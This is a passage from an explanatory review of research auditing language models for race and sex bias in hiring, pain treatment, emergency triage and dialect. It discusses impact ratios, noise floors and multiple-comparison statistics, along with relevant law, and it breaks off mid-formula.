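The form of the answer also affects how much bias a test detects. If a model rates a man's work 1.5% more highly, the difference will appear in nearly every salary estimate but will change yes-or-no decisions only in borderline cases. A small preference for men on pay can therefore coexist with a callback gap near zero. It can't by itself produce a callback gap in favour of women, so something else must cause that gap.

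Adding the two effects together would hide both. Suppose a firm considers 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications, and hires 50 of the men at $100,000 each and 52 of the women at $98,000 each. Two men lost jobs because of their sex, and 52 women are underpaid because of theirs. Yet the firm seems to favour women slightly if we compare only total pay, which is $5,096,000 for the women and $5,000,000 for the men. The two harms don't cancel out, because they fall on different people.

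### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Regulators mostly use a simpler measure than a matched test. The impact ratio compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. If it selects a share $r_g$ of the applicants in group $g$, that group's ratio is

$$\text{IR}_g = \frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}$$

where the denominator is the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, has a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. It treats a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign of disparate impact.

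Suppose a tool selects 56% of one group and 54% of another. The ratio is 54/56 = 0.96, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The lower rate would have to fall below 44.8%, a gap of more than 11 points, to be flagged. The 2-point gap would still mean 200 fewer interviews per 10,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would also be statistically significant.

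The same rule applied to matched candidates gives these results. The rates for the two models are approximate.

| Test | Lower callback rate | Higher callback rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago (2004) | 6.45% (Black) | 9.65% (White) | 0.67 |
| 108 large US firms (2022) | 23.0% (Black) | 25.1% (White) | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.9% (Black) | 92.1% (White) | 0.98 |
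| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1% (men) | 27.9% (women) | 0.79 |

The large firms pass on average, even though their racial gap is one of the best documented in hiring research. GPT-3.5 passes with a nearly perfect score, but its result looks worse when measured by rejections, because it rejected Black candidates about 27% more often than White ones. Of the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, only Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is large enough to fail, and it fails narrowly.

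Auditors usually calculate the ratio of selection rates from real applicants, who are not matched on qualifications, so it can be wrong in either direction. If the women in a pool are better qualified, a fair tool might select 60% of them and 50% of the men. The men's ratio would be 0.83, close to the level that triggers a warning. A tool biased against women might select 50% of each group and score a perfect 1.0, even though it rejected one in six of the women who deserved an interview.

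The ratio also depends on which rating the employer uses as the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues calculated it for the real teaching applicants, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5 more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups passed at almost the same rate. The differences were uncertain because the groups were small, but an employer who could choose the cut-off after seeing the results could probably find one that gave a passing ratio.

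Stanford researchers found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Matched tests also miss some problems, but different ones from audits, so it makes sense for an employer to run both.

### Hiring law and the case against Workday

New York City was the first place in the United States to require audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex, and must publish them. But the law requires nothing further if the audit finds a disparity, as Gaebler and colleagues point out. The city confirms this in its guidance, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Employers also decide for themselves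 whether the law applies to them, and they published only 19 audits in its first six months.

The city has enforced even these duties weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and checked compliance. That may be changing, as the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). The city has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

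State law may matter more to an applicant than city law. New York State has amended its human rights law to expressly prohibit any neutral employment practice that has a discriminatory impact, whatever the employer intended, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026). An employer may therefore be free to ignore a poor impact ratio under city law but still face the same published figure as evidence in a lawsuit under state law.

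The best-known lawsuit is against Workday, which supplies hiring software. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true, and audits of general-purpose models can't settle that either. Most of the recent models in those audits leaned towards Black and female candidates, but Workday's software is a different system. Someone would have to test it directly, preferably on the kinds of applications it received.

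The European Union's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Even if nobody sues, providers must document how they manage risks and data, be transparent and make human oversight possible. The four-fifths rule is American, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi advise companies in Europe to adapt their tests to the characteristics and legal standards that apply there. A separate EU directive requires employers and workers' representatives to assess pay jointly when men's and women's pay in a category of workers differs by at least 5% without an objective reason. Keita and colleagues mention the directive only for scale, but their ten salary gaps would all be below 5%.

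Human oversight does not reliably prevent biased screening. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated model that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

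## Pain treatment and triage

Doctors in the United States do not treat everyone's pain equally. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews cite evidence that racial and ethnic minorities get less pain relief than White patients, and that 56% of men and 45% of women with similar pain scores received an opioid in one emergency department. A model trained on medical text from this system could have learned the same biases. Young and Matthews tested 17 models and found almost no such bias, although other medical audits of language models report large effects of a patient's sex or background.

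### Eight versions of the same patient

Study 1 tested four small open models on six short cases, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The patient was a man or a woman and was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, which makes eight identities. Each case indicated the patient's identity with either a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or just a name. The researchers compared each of the other seven identities with the White man on the same case.

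In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A copied number can't show bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as "pacing the room, unable to sit still, grimacing".

Study 2 covered 24 configurations of the 17 models, each a single model at one reasoning setting. All 24 answered the six cases, and 17 of the configurations also answered 50 cases that a clinician wrote for the public dataset Q-Pain. In the Q-Pain cases, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

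The differences in pain ratings were tiny, at most 0.12 points in Study 1 and 0.17 points on the Q-Pain cases. Even the 0.12-point difference may reflect one name more than any group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the White man's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, almost entirely because it gave low ratings to one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The average difference from the other name, Todd Walsh, was 0.01. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have reported a bias against White men.

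### Correcting for 1,386 comparisons

Of Study 2's 1,386 comparisons between the White man and another identity, 25 were significant at the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone could produce up to 69 significant results on average.

Young and Matthews corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a study reports as findings. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank $k$ at which

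$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The results with the $k$ smallest p-values then count as findings. With 1,386 comparisons, a single finding would need a p-value below 0.000036, while ten findings would each need a p-value below 0.00036. None of the 25 results qualified.

The researchers also used the Holm correction on each group of seven comparisons that shared a configuration, cue, set of cases and outcome. The smallest of the seven p-values must be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on. Six comparisons passed, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

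These six results came from five of the 102 groups of Q-Pain comparisons, and chance could produce false findings in about five groups. But all six favoured Black patients, which would not be expected by chance. With men and women pooled, 15 of the 17 configurations also rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' when the prompt stated race, with a median difference of 0.03 points. There may well be a real tilt towards Black patients, but it is far too small to matter for the pain ratings.

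The study was less thorough than its 1,386 comparisons suggest, because 672 of them used the six short cases and could never have survived correction for multiple comparisons. The test measures how often random plus and minus signs on the case averages would produce a difference as large as the real one. Six cases have only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Leaving these comparisons out would not have changed the result, because the smallest p-value among the other 714 was about 0.0007, and even one finding would have required a p-value below 0.00007.

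### Why "no difference detected" is not "no difference"

A study can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because it has too little data. The minimum detectable effect helps to separate these explanations. It is the smallest true difference that a study would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDE} = 2.80\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For Gemma 3's opioid decisions in Study 1, $s$ was about 0.235 with 30 pairs per identity, so the minimum detectable effect was 12 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap would have taken about 173 pairs.

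Even that is optimistic when applied to other patients, because the 30 pairs came from only six cases. When Young and Matthews treated each case as one observation, the confidence intervals for opioid decisions extended as far as −25 and +20 percentage points. The 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency department would fall well within that range. Study 1 therefore can't show that the models it tested prescribe opioids equally.

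In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the measured difference lies entirely within it. A difference can be statistically significant and still pass. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning off rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.067 to 0.227. The interval excludes zero but is well inside a margin of one point.

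On the Q-Pain cases, each outcome had 238 comparisons:

| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) |
| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) |
| High dose | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) |

The main margin for pain ratings is generous. It is half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain, but it would still allow a consistent error of nearly one point against a whole group, which would be worrying. The results with a margin of 0.25 points are much more reassuring. The evidence on doses is weaker, since about half of the comparisons could not rule out a gap of 5 percentage points.

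Some of the equivalence may also come from easy cases. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and a preference is more likely to show in a borderline case than in one where nearly everybody gets the drug. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six short cases a fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was. This is equal treatment, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave if it took more account of the patient.

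The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the same 50 cases, with race and sex stated in the prompt, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the White man 6% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 93% of the time. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one compressed on a local computer and one running online, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one copy applies to another.

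### The noise floor

Many medical audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the patient's identity does. Some of those answers would have changed even if the identity had stayed the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many by giving a medical agent the same 16 invented cases ten times each. The agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, made six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient.

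Ten runs make 45 pairs, so there were 45 × 16 × 6 = 4,320 comparisons. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%, which is the noise floor. It ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so the model may have interpreted the question differently each time. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

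If a model says yes with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $f = 2p(1-p)$. If the probability is $p_0$ for one patient and $p_1$ for another, the expected flip rate is

$$d = p_0(1-p_1)+p_1(1-p_0) = \frac{f_0+f_1}{2} + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The flip rate is thus the average of the two patients' noise floors plus the *square* of the difference in treatment. A 10-point difference adds only one point to the flip rate, because 0.1² = 0.01. These three invented models show how misleading the comparison can be:

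| Model | Men offered an opioid | Women offered an opioid | Noise floor for men | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex | 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Favours men | 30% | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Favours men in half the cases and women in the other half | 90%, then 60% | 60%, then 90% | 33% | 42% |

The model that favours men has a flip rate below the floor, even though it offers opioids to a third fewer women than men. Its answers for women are more consistent than those for men, which lowers the flip rate. The last model's flip rate is above the floor, so the patient's sex does affect its answers, but it offers opioids to 75% of women and 75% of men.

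Counting the flips in each direction solves the first problem. In 1,000 pairs, the model that favours men would offer the opioid only to the man about 240 times and only to the woman about 140 times. As with OpenAI's net stereotype measure, the difference between the two counts equals the gap in treatment, here 10 points. McNemar's test can check whether the split could easily be due to chance. Counting by direction would still miss the last model, whose preferences cancel out, so it also helps to break the results down by type of case.

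Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the floor for each decision and for both patients, at the settings the hospital will use, and testing the direction separately. They warn that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness.

That warning applies to the pain study too. On the Q-Pain cases, changing the patient's identity changed the answer only 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt did (the median across configurations, cues and outcomes). For a yes-or-no answer, that excess could reflect a difference of about 7 points in the rate of yes answers, since 0.07² is about 0.005. The average differences are therefore stronger evidence against bias, because they are signed.

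### Triage after swapping sex

In triage, hospital staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models to do this on the standard American scale, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They used real records from a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and made a second version of each record with the opposite sex and a matching name, for a total of 9,346 pairs.

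Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the pairs received different levels. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to sex, because these rates exceed the 5% they had allowed for random variation. But they reran identical prompts on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 2 of its 499 answers changed.

The "blind" condition in their experiment gives a rough noise floor for all five. They removed the name, age and sex from every record, so the two versions in each pair had the same text and any flip between them was noise. The ratio in the table is the number of flips in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

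| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate, blind | Ratio | Ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate is not evidence of sex bias, because the model disagreed with itself on 63.5% of identical records, even at temperature zero. It is also too erratic to use for triage. The blind records lacked the patient's age, which may have made them harder to judge, so the baseline rate of disagreement on the full records could be lower.

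DeepSeek showed the clearest bias in the study. The bias did not appear in its flip rate, because it changed its answer about as often for identical records as for a man and a woman. When the sexes were shown, however, about 765 flips put the woman at the less urgent level and 356 put the man there. About 561 in each direction, plus or minus 17, would be expected by chance. In the blind condition, the two directions were equal. The gap was widest for chest pain, where 91 flips put the woman at the less urgent level and 10 put the man there.

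The net effect was about 4.4% of all pairs for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Gemini, which is smaller than a ratio of 2.15 suggests. On this scale, the results are similar to those of a French study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions, in which identical cases got a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. Young and Matthews describe their effects as much larger than the French ones, but they compare a ratio of flips with what seems to be a difference in rates.

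The missing floors also make one of the more surprising results hard to interpret. When the researchers told the models to ignore demographics, Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. They suggest that the instruction drew attention to the patient's sex. It may equally have made the answers less stable for everyone, and only repeating identical prompts with the same instruction could distinguish between these explanations.

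### Labels in emergency cases

In the largest medical audit, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, and that the patterns remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

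*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, describes the method in more detail. A model wrote 500 cases, and each case had 24 versions, 23 with a label such as "Black" or "unhoused" and one with no label. Nine models answered four questions about each version, covering urgency, further tests, admission and mental health assessment.

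The effects varied greatly between questions. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients labelled homeless than for unlabelled patients. But across all nine models, the label "Black" raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That result had a p-value of 0.02 and would probably not have been significant after a correction for 23 groups.

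The noise floor matters less for these results than for a flip rate, because Omar and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of cases, and random changes mostly cancel out in an average. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the final study also repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions. Individual answers could still have changed often, as long as about as many changed in each direction.

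### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree much less when compared trait by trait. On race, Omar and colleagues found that models treated Black patients as slightly more urgent, and the pain study found slightly higher pain ratings for them. The largest effects in the Mount Sinai work were for homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity, which the pain study did not test. Another triage study, which Young and Matthews describe, fits this pattern. A history of homelessness, mental illness or substance use changed priorities in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

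The choice of baseline also affects what a comparison measures. Omar and colleagues compared a labelled patient with an unlabelled one, and the presence of a label can imply that the information is relevant. A doctor who reads that a patient with a sprained ankle is bisexual may wonder why anyone wrote it down. In the pain study, every patient, including the White man, had a label or a name, so the comparison isolated the effect of the identity given in the prompt.

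Some tasks also leave more room for stereotypes. Deciding whether to order a mental health assessment is less clear-cut than rating the pain of a broken thigh bone. A model has even more freedom when it invents the patient. Young and Matthews recount that GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients when Zack and colleagues (2024) asked it to write medical cases. That result is now mostly of historical interest, but it concerned teaching material, and stereotypes there can shape what students expect to see.

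Newer models may also be fairer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on the Q-Pain cases, while the models from 2025 and 2026 mostly didn't. But a model's age can't explain everything, since DeepSeek-V3.1 is from 2025 and still rated women as less urgent. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. The pain study found no such pattern in several Qwen models, though the versions and tasks may have differed. Running the pain study's models on the Mount Sinai cases would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the task.

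Names and labels may suggest different things about the same patient, so the choice between them can change the result too. The form of the question can also change it, and a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and triage found that whether the question asked for a rating or a ranking could matter as much as the patient's name.

### When sex or ancestry is medically relevant

A good triage model should sometimes rate a woman as more urgent than a man with the same symptoms. For example, a 25-year-old woman with severe lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her and which a man can't have. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases in which swapping the sex made no sense, such as complaints about pregnancy or the prostate. They kept ordinary abdominal pain, so some of the flips they counted may have been correct. DeepSeek's flips can't have been mainly correct for this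 reason, since for abdominal pain it gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.4 times as often as the man.

Chest pain is harder to judge because men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, which might justify a small difference in urgency. But Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men of the same age. A model that makes women wait longer because they are less likely to be having a heart attack could seriously harm those who are.

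Sickle cell disease is more common in people of African descent, so ancestry may be a reason to test for it. But the patient in the pain study's sickle cell case had already been diagnosed, so race was not a reason to give more or less pain relief. White patients with the disease are unusual in the United States, however, and that might affect a model's answers. Young and Matthews repeated the analysis of Study 1 without this case and reached the same conclusions.

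An auditor who waits to see the results before deciding which differences are justified can excuse almost anything. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this by listing in advance which direction of difference would be medically defensible for each trait and task. Such a list still depends on current medical practice, which may be biased. If the guidelines recommend too little pain treatment for everyone equally, a model that follows them will pass the audit.

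## Names, dialect and stated identity

Most of the audits described so far identify a person by a name or label. A chatbot may have neither, but it always has the user's own words, and groups differ on average in how they write. Tests that change the wording instead of the name have found unequal treatment that name tests miss. They also show that two cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, which is a problem for any audit that relies on a single cue.

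### The same statement in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how models react to African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge what the speakers are like.

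The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives.

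Let $t_i^A$ and $t_i^S$ be the African American and Standard versions of statement $i$, and let $v(t)$ be the prompt that contains statement $t$. If $p(x\mid v(t))$ is the probability of adjective $x$ as the next word, the score over $n$ pairs is

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(x\mid v(t_i^{A}))}{p(x\mid v(t_i^{S}))}$$

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the African American English version and 0.2% after the other, that pair contributes ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. Using a ratio keeps common adjectives from scoring higher just because they are common.

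The adjectives came from a series of surveys, the first in 1933, that asked Americans which traits they associated with various ethnic groups. When the prompt named the race, GPT-4's five strongest associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than those in any of the surveys, including the one from 1933.

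The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that language models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across 84 occupations, the average association score was −0.046, meaning that a typical job was about 4.5% less likely to follow the dialect version of a text than the standard English version. That average is weak evidence on its own, since a model may expect a more casual word after a casual sentence. The ranking of the jobs is harder to explain that way. Lower-prestige jobs generally had a stronger association with the dialect, though this relationship was not statistically significant in GPT-3.5 (p = 0.3).

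Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers.

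The researchers adjusted each outcome for how likely it was when the prompt contained no statement, so these rates don't show how often the models would recommend the death penalty. For example, adding a statement might lower the probability a model gives "life" from 90% to 85% and raise the probability of "death" from 10% to 15%. "Death" has become 1.5 times as likely and "life" slightly less likely, so the case counts as a death sentence, although the model would still usually answer "life". Both dialects got the same adjustment, so the gap between them is still evidence of unequal treatment.

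Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors adequately explained the stereotypes triggered by African American English. Eight features of the dialect, including "finna" for something about to happen, each triggered the stereotypes separately.

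### Whether newer models still react to dialect

Ten of the 12 model versions in the study belonged to the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, which predate chat assistants. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer the model. To see what that training did, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3. When the prompt named the race, GPT-3.5 associated much more favourable traits with Black people than GPT-3 did. The traits associated with the dialect had an average favourability of −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2, which is not a significant difference. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison can only suggest what the feedback training did. Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt named the race, but more when only the dialect signalled it.

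Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated part of the test on three newer models. They asked each model to choose three adjectives per statement from a short list. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chose "lazy", "dirty" or "stupid" for 5 of its 45 adjectives after statements in Standard American English and 24 of 45 after statements in African American English. Asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 8 of the 15 Standard American English statements and 14 of the 15 African American English ones. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, two small open models, also chose "lazy" more often for African American English, but they showed little or no difference on the job question.

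The 15 pairs are not perfectly matched. In one pair, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swearword, and in another, both versions contain "ain't". The test is also too small to estimate how strong the effect is. But a difference of 5 against 24 is large enough to show that at least one recent commercial model still reacts to how a statement is worded. A model that screens applicants' messages or social media posts could do the same.

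### Wording associated with women

Style can matter even when everyone writes in the same dialect. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, started with 427 real requests to chatbots for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "together", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features and used "I" and "my".

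Raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests asked for the same task as the original. Van Koevering and Field then sent both versions to GPT-4 and three open models. Replies to the woman-associated wording were generally easier to read and used shorter words, most clearly in emails. GPT-4's replies were also less formal in all three kinds of document. The evidence that replies were shorter comes mainly from GPT-4's emails. Replies did not differ significantly on measures of politeness or of confident, authoritative language.

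Van Koevering and Field tested whether the differences arise because models match the user's style, which many users would want. The complexity or formality of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the same quality of the reply, and only 3.7% for the formality of emails. They conclude that matching can't account for the differences, and Van Koevering repeats this in an interview with Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*.

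That conclusion doesn't follow from those figures, which are shares of all the variation between replies. Much of that variation comes from users wanting different documents. If two groups of replies of equal size differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the gap makes up only about 2% of the total variation, so style-matching that explains 3.7% could produce the whole gap. Comparing woman-associated and man-associated requests that are equally formal would be more informative. Van Koevering and Field do have better evidence against simple copying, since hedges and similar features repeated in the replies accounted for only part of the difference, and only on a few measures.

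If the scores cover the whole reply, some of the simpler language may be in the chat rather than the email. In the study's own example, "Compose an email" became "Let's compose an email together", and the reply to the rewritten prompt began with a chatty offer of help before the draft. The effect on a typical woman's request is also probably smaller, because the rewriting combines several features in one request, whereas tag questions appeared in fewer than 1% of real prompts.

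Simpler language isn't always worse, but a job applicant who wants a formal letter could lose out without knowing why, and so could a man who writes in the same style. Dunham reports that adding a male or female name to the request had virtually no effect. A test that only varied names would therefore have found almost no bias in these models, just as a test that only swaps labels would miss most of the gap in investment advice.

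### Four cues for the same group

If names and wording give different results, an audit's conclusion may depend on which one the auditor picked. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or sex, and required models to answer with yes, no or a number.

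They started with 14,440 base prompts and four kinds of cue:

- a first name, in a note imitating a chatbot's memory of the user
- a stated identity in the same kind of note, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a translation of the request into African American English

The models were GPT-5.2 and two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue. If $Y_i^{c,g}$ is the average answer to prompt $i$ with cue $c$ for group $g$, and $Y_i^0$ is the answer with no cue, the shift is

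$$d_i^{c,g} = Y_i^{c,g} - Y_i^0$$

They then calculated how closely the shifts for one cue and group tracked the shifts for another across all the prompts.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, two collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
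| Same race, dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |

The way the prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled. For example, including any first name in a note might raise the recommended salary for a software engineer and lower it for a nurse, whether the name is Tyrone or one more common among White men.

Correlation ignores constant differences, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean that Black and White users got the same answers. If a model told every Black user to ask for exactly $1,000 less, the two sets of shifts would still have a correlation of 1. The low figure for dialect may be partly noise, because each prompt had only one dialect translation. Each prompt had 100 Black-associated names from each list, so random variation in the name results mostly averaged out.

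Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average outcomes directly. In eight of their nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of sex in eight of the nine. For example, GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others. A single cue would have disagreed with the direction found by most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex, though the most common direction isn't necessarily the true one. Many of the gaps for names and earlier conversations were also close to zero, so some of these reversals are between small effects.

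An auditor who finds that a model disadvantages "Black users" has usually shown something narrower, such as that it recommends lower salaries to users with certain first names. Supporting the broader claim requires results in the same direction from several cues. In Llama's legal advice, for example, Black users were less likely to get a favourable answer under various cues, though the size of the gap varied. When cues give conflicting results, Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each result separately instead of averaging them. The most relevant cue is the one the model will receive in use, which is often a name for a résumé screener and mostly the user's writing for a chatbot.

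### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that models often don't recognise the group. Tonneau and colleagues showed the same prompts to the models again and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. This is how often two of them identified the users meant to be Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
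| Earlier conversation | Below 2% | Below 2% |

A clean result on first names may therefore only mean that the model missed the cue. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it took the user to be Black than when it took them to be White, after accounting for readability, while the race that the cue was supposed to signal had no significant effect. (What a model answers when someone asks about race isn't necessarily what influenced its advice.)

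Cues also change a prompt in other ways. An earlier conversation makes it longer and adds new topics, and a dialect translation changes the grammar of the request. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with average outcomes between 8% lower and 8% higher than for the standard version. So a model can treat dialect speakers differently even when its answers don't show that it associates the dialect with a race.

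### What a name can and cannot signal

Names are the most common cue in hiring audits, but they can suggest social class as well as race. Researchers can separate the two by choosing names for each race from families with similar levels of education and checking whether the racial gap remains. They should also control for age, since names go in and out of fashion and a Gary is usually older than a Tyler. If the White names in an audit were popular in the 1990s and the Black names in the 1970s, what looks like racial bias could be a preference for younger applicants.

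A model can also react to one particular name, as with Greg Baker in the pain study. Running the same name a thousand more times doesn't help, because it only measures the reaction to that name more precisely. If the average outcomes for individual names within a group have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the audit uses $k$ names per group, the standard error of the gap between two groups is at least

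$$\text{SE} = \tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

An 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $g$ requires the gap to be 2.80 standard errors, so

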